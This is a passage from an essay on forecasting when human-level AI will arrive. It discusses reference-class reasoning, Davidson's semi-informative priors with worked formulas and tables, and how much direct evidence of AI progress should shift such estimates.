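Hanson concluded that another jump was perhaps already overdue, and that after it the economy would double every week to a month. Dividing 15 years by the speedups in the table gives slower doubling times, from 3 to 14 weeks. The timing of the jump is even less certain. The first three eras lasted about 16, 9 and 7 doublings, and the industrial era has had between 5 and 20, depending on which of its doubling times one uses. The class also combines unlike quantities, because the figures in the first row measure brain size and those in the second measure population.

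Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). A commenter had put the singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson put it in a class with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design. The first class suggests that nothing will happen, the second that growth will jump across the whole economy, and the third that something will happen for which history is almost no guide. Whatever happens, people will say afterward that the class that fits was the right one all along.

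Yudkowsky accepts that outside views work in the experiments that made them famous. In one, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls, but AI has no comparable set of past cases.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and that the two views are ends of a continuum. He suggested comparing the track records of the concepts each side relies on, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". That is a fair challenge, because Yudkowsky's method also has little track record. He prefers to reason about causes and make only vague predictions, which are hard to score.

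Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI forecasts have changed a lot, argued in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people should stop using the term. He had heard it used for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, adjusting for bias by feel, and finding an idea too weird. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thought the term gave the other methods credibility that reference classes had earned in experiments.

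In a critical review below the post, the reviewer argues that misuse is a poor reason to drop a useful term and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this more moderate proposal very sensible but stood by his own.

His distinction between a reference class and an analogy is useful either way. A reference class needs many cases that closely resemble the one in question, while an analogy can rest on a few loosely similar cases. By that standard, the fusion joke is an analogy, so it can suggest what might go wrong with AI but can't give a probability.

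### What seventy years of failure are worth

Skeptics can also point to AI's own record. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and have not succeeded. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) works out how much weight to give this record.

He starts with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). Counting the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 as failed tries gives a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 percent chance in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

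Davidson therefore lets the first-year chance be 1/k, where k can be any number. After n failed years, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(k + n), so the chance of another failure is (k + n − 1)/(k + n). Multiplying these chances over m years cancels almost everything and leaves (k + n − 1)/(k + n + m − 1). The chance of success within m more years is what remains:

m / (k − 1 + n + m).

The table applies this to the next 20 years, first as if nobody had ever tried and then after 70 years without success, from 1956 to 2026.

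| First-year chance | Chance within 20 years, no failures | Chance within 20 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 22% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The 70 failures should greatly surprise someone who expected AI almost immediately. They should hardly change the forecast of someone who thought from the start that AI would probably take centuries, because that person expected them. A skeptic who gives AI less than a 5 percent chance in the next 20 years is therefore relying mostly on a view of how hard the problem looked in 1956, and only slightly on the failures since.

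This formula also explains the fusion joke. The chance of success reaches 50 percent when m equals k − 1 + n, so each failed year adds a year to the median wait. The median arrival date therefore moves two years later per calendar year, a slip rate of 2. Peter Turchi remembered the same rate from his decades in fusion research. A forecaster who learns each year only that the technology still hasn't arrived should have a slip rate of 2. If the dates slip more slowly or move closer, the forecaster must be responding to something else, whether evidence or fashion.

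### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which a few dozen people worked on AI should count less than a year in which many thousands did. Davidson's second version therefore counts each 1 percent increase in researchers' total years of work. Effort in American research as a whole grew by about 4.3 percent a year, or about four such increases, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11 percent a year, or about ten. Each year of AI research therefore counts as roughly 2.5 years of ordinary research.

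The 70 failed years then count as 175 failed attempts, and the next 20 years as 50 attempts. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of success within 20 years is 50/(299 + 175 + 50), or almost 10 percent, about twice the earlier figure. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future attempts, but the added failures matter little when the starting chance is low. With a first-year chance of 1/2, the two effects cancel and the 20-year chance stays at 22 percent.

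Davidson's third version counts increases in the computing used to train the largest AI system. He assumed that five doublings of computing were equivalent to one doubling of research effort. On his figures, the years from 1956 to 2020 count as roughly 190 ordinary years. The 16 years to 2036 count as another 36 if the largest training run costs $100 million by then, or 70 if it costs $100 billion. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance by 2036 is about 7 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second. The $100 million figure was his conservative assumption, but GPT-4 had already cost more than that by 2023.

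The estimate also depends on the date from which we start counting failures. If no computer before about 2000 was powerful enough for human-level AI, then earlier failures are poor evidence of how hard the problem is. Davidson gave this possibility some weight, which raised his estimates.

### Davidson's own classes

The first-year chance has the largest effect on the result. Davidson chose it using four reference classes, though he considered all the arguments from them fairly weak. The last column shows the formula's result for each class, counting calendar years.

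| Class | First-year chance | Chance within 20 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.6% to 14% |
| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 11% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 9% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 8% |

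Davidson considered the first class the most relevant. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Counting 75 years from 1956 gives 2031, but the list leaves out the fields that failed, so he lowered his estimate. The conjectures had the best data, but he considered them the least relevant because solving one doesn't seem much like building a general AI.

Davidson settled on about 1/300. His central estimates of the probability of human-level AI by 2036 were 4 percent when he measured progress in years, 8 percent in research effort and 15 percent in computing. He combined these, giving some weight to AI being impossible, and got 8 percent, though he found anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible. So even a careful use of reference classes left an 18-fold range, and Davidson acknowledged that other people would choose different classes.

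Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that Davidson's model treats AI development as a sequence of separate trials. One commenter on it objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning for AI, so neither does its probability. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same estimate should apply to other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading or greatly extended lifespans. Davidson had partly anticipated this problem with his second class, which is meant to stop the method from predicting an unrealistic number of great inventions per decade.

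Davidson also tested whether the result depends on treating AI as a single achievement. If AI requires several independent achievements, success in the first few years is very unlikely, so keeping the total chance for the first century fixed moves some of it into later decades. The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent with one achievement to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred, so the number of achievements affects the result less than the assumed first-year chance does.

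The model's biggest omission, a deliberate one, is evidence about how close AI is and how fast it is improving. Davidson says some people consider this the most important evidence there is. The model would give the same answer in 2026 even if the best program in the world could play only checkers. In 2021 he thought the omission made the model's near-term probabilities too high, because AI was then far from general. After five more years of progress, it probably makes them too low.

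### When direct evidence should count for more

Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point that other evidence would change. If a class gives human-level AI a 5 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, the odds are 1 to 19. Evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if AI is that close as if it isn't would change the odds to 10 to 19, a chance of 34 percent. Evidence a hundred times as likely would instead raise the chance from 5 to 84 percent. With a more generous class that gives a 14 percent chance, the same hundredfold evidence would raise it to 94 percent, so strong enough evidence makes the choice of class much less important.

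It is hard to judge how strongly technical progress suggests that a goal is near. Fast progress on a technical measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because fusion also made such progress while power plants remained decades away. If a measure would improve quickly whether or not the goal was near, its improvement should barely change anyone's estimate of how near the goal is.

Flyvbjerg sensibly says managers may use a smaller correction than the class suggests only if they have evidence that they would estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did. Kahneman's curriculum expert faced the same test when someone asked whether his team was more skilled than earlier ones, and he said no. An enthusiast's confidence or a detailed plan isn't enough, since the people behind the failed projects had those too.

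AI sells before it is finished, and its costs fall very quickly. Fusion and flying cars stalled in large part because they lacked these advantages, so the advantages should outweigh their record when predicting whether AI will become cheap and widely used. They are weaker evidence that AI will reach human level, because much of the remaining work is hard to check, and AI has no clear advantage over the stalled technologies in that kind of work.

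Evidence about that remaining work would therefore count most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organization RAND, suggests watching whether the next, much more expensive models can solve genuinely new kinds of problems. It also suggests that people who expect AI to take a long time should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or does more than half of AI research. The longest time horizon on METR's tasks is now about one working week, so AI may be close to completing several-week projects.

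A reference class should still outweigh direct evidence when there are many similar cases and the forecaster's reasons for optimism are the usual ones. Parts of the AI industry fit this description. Companies regularly promise new abilities by a certain date, and Benjamin Todd found that their leaders tend to be too optimistic. Data centers are large construction projects, much like the ones Flyvbjerg studied. The Edinburgh tram finished late despite its promoters' assurances, and a company that promises to finish a data center on time because this project is different deserves about as little trust.
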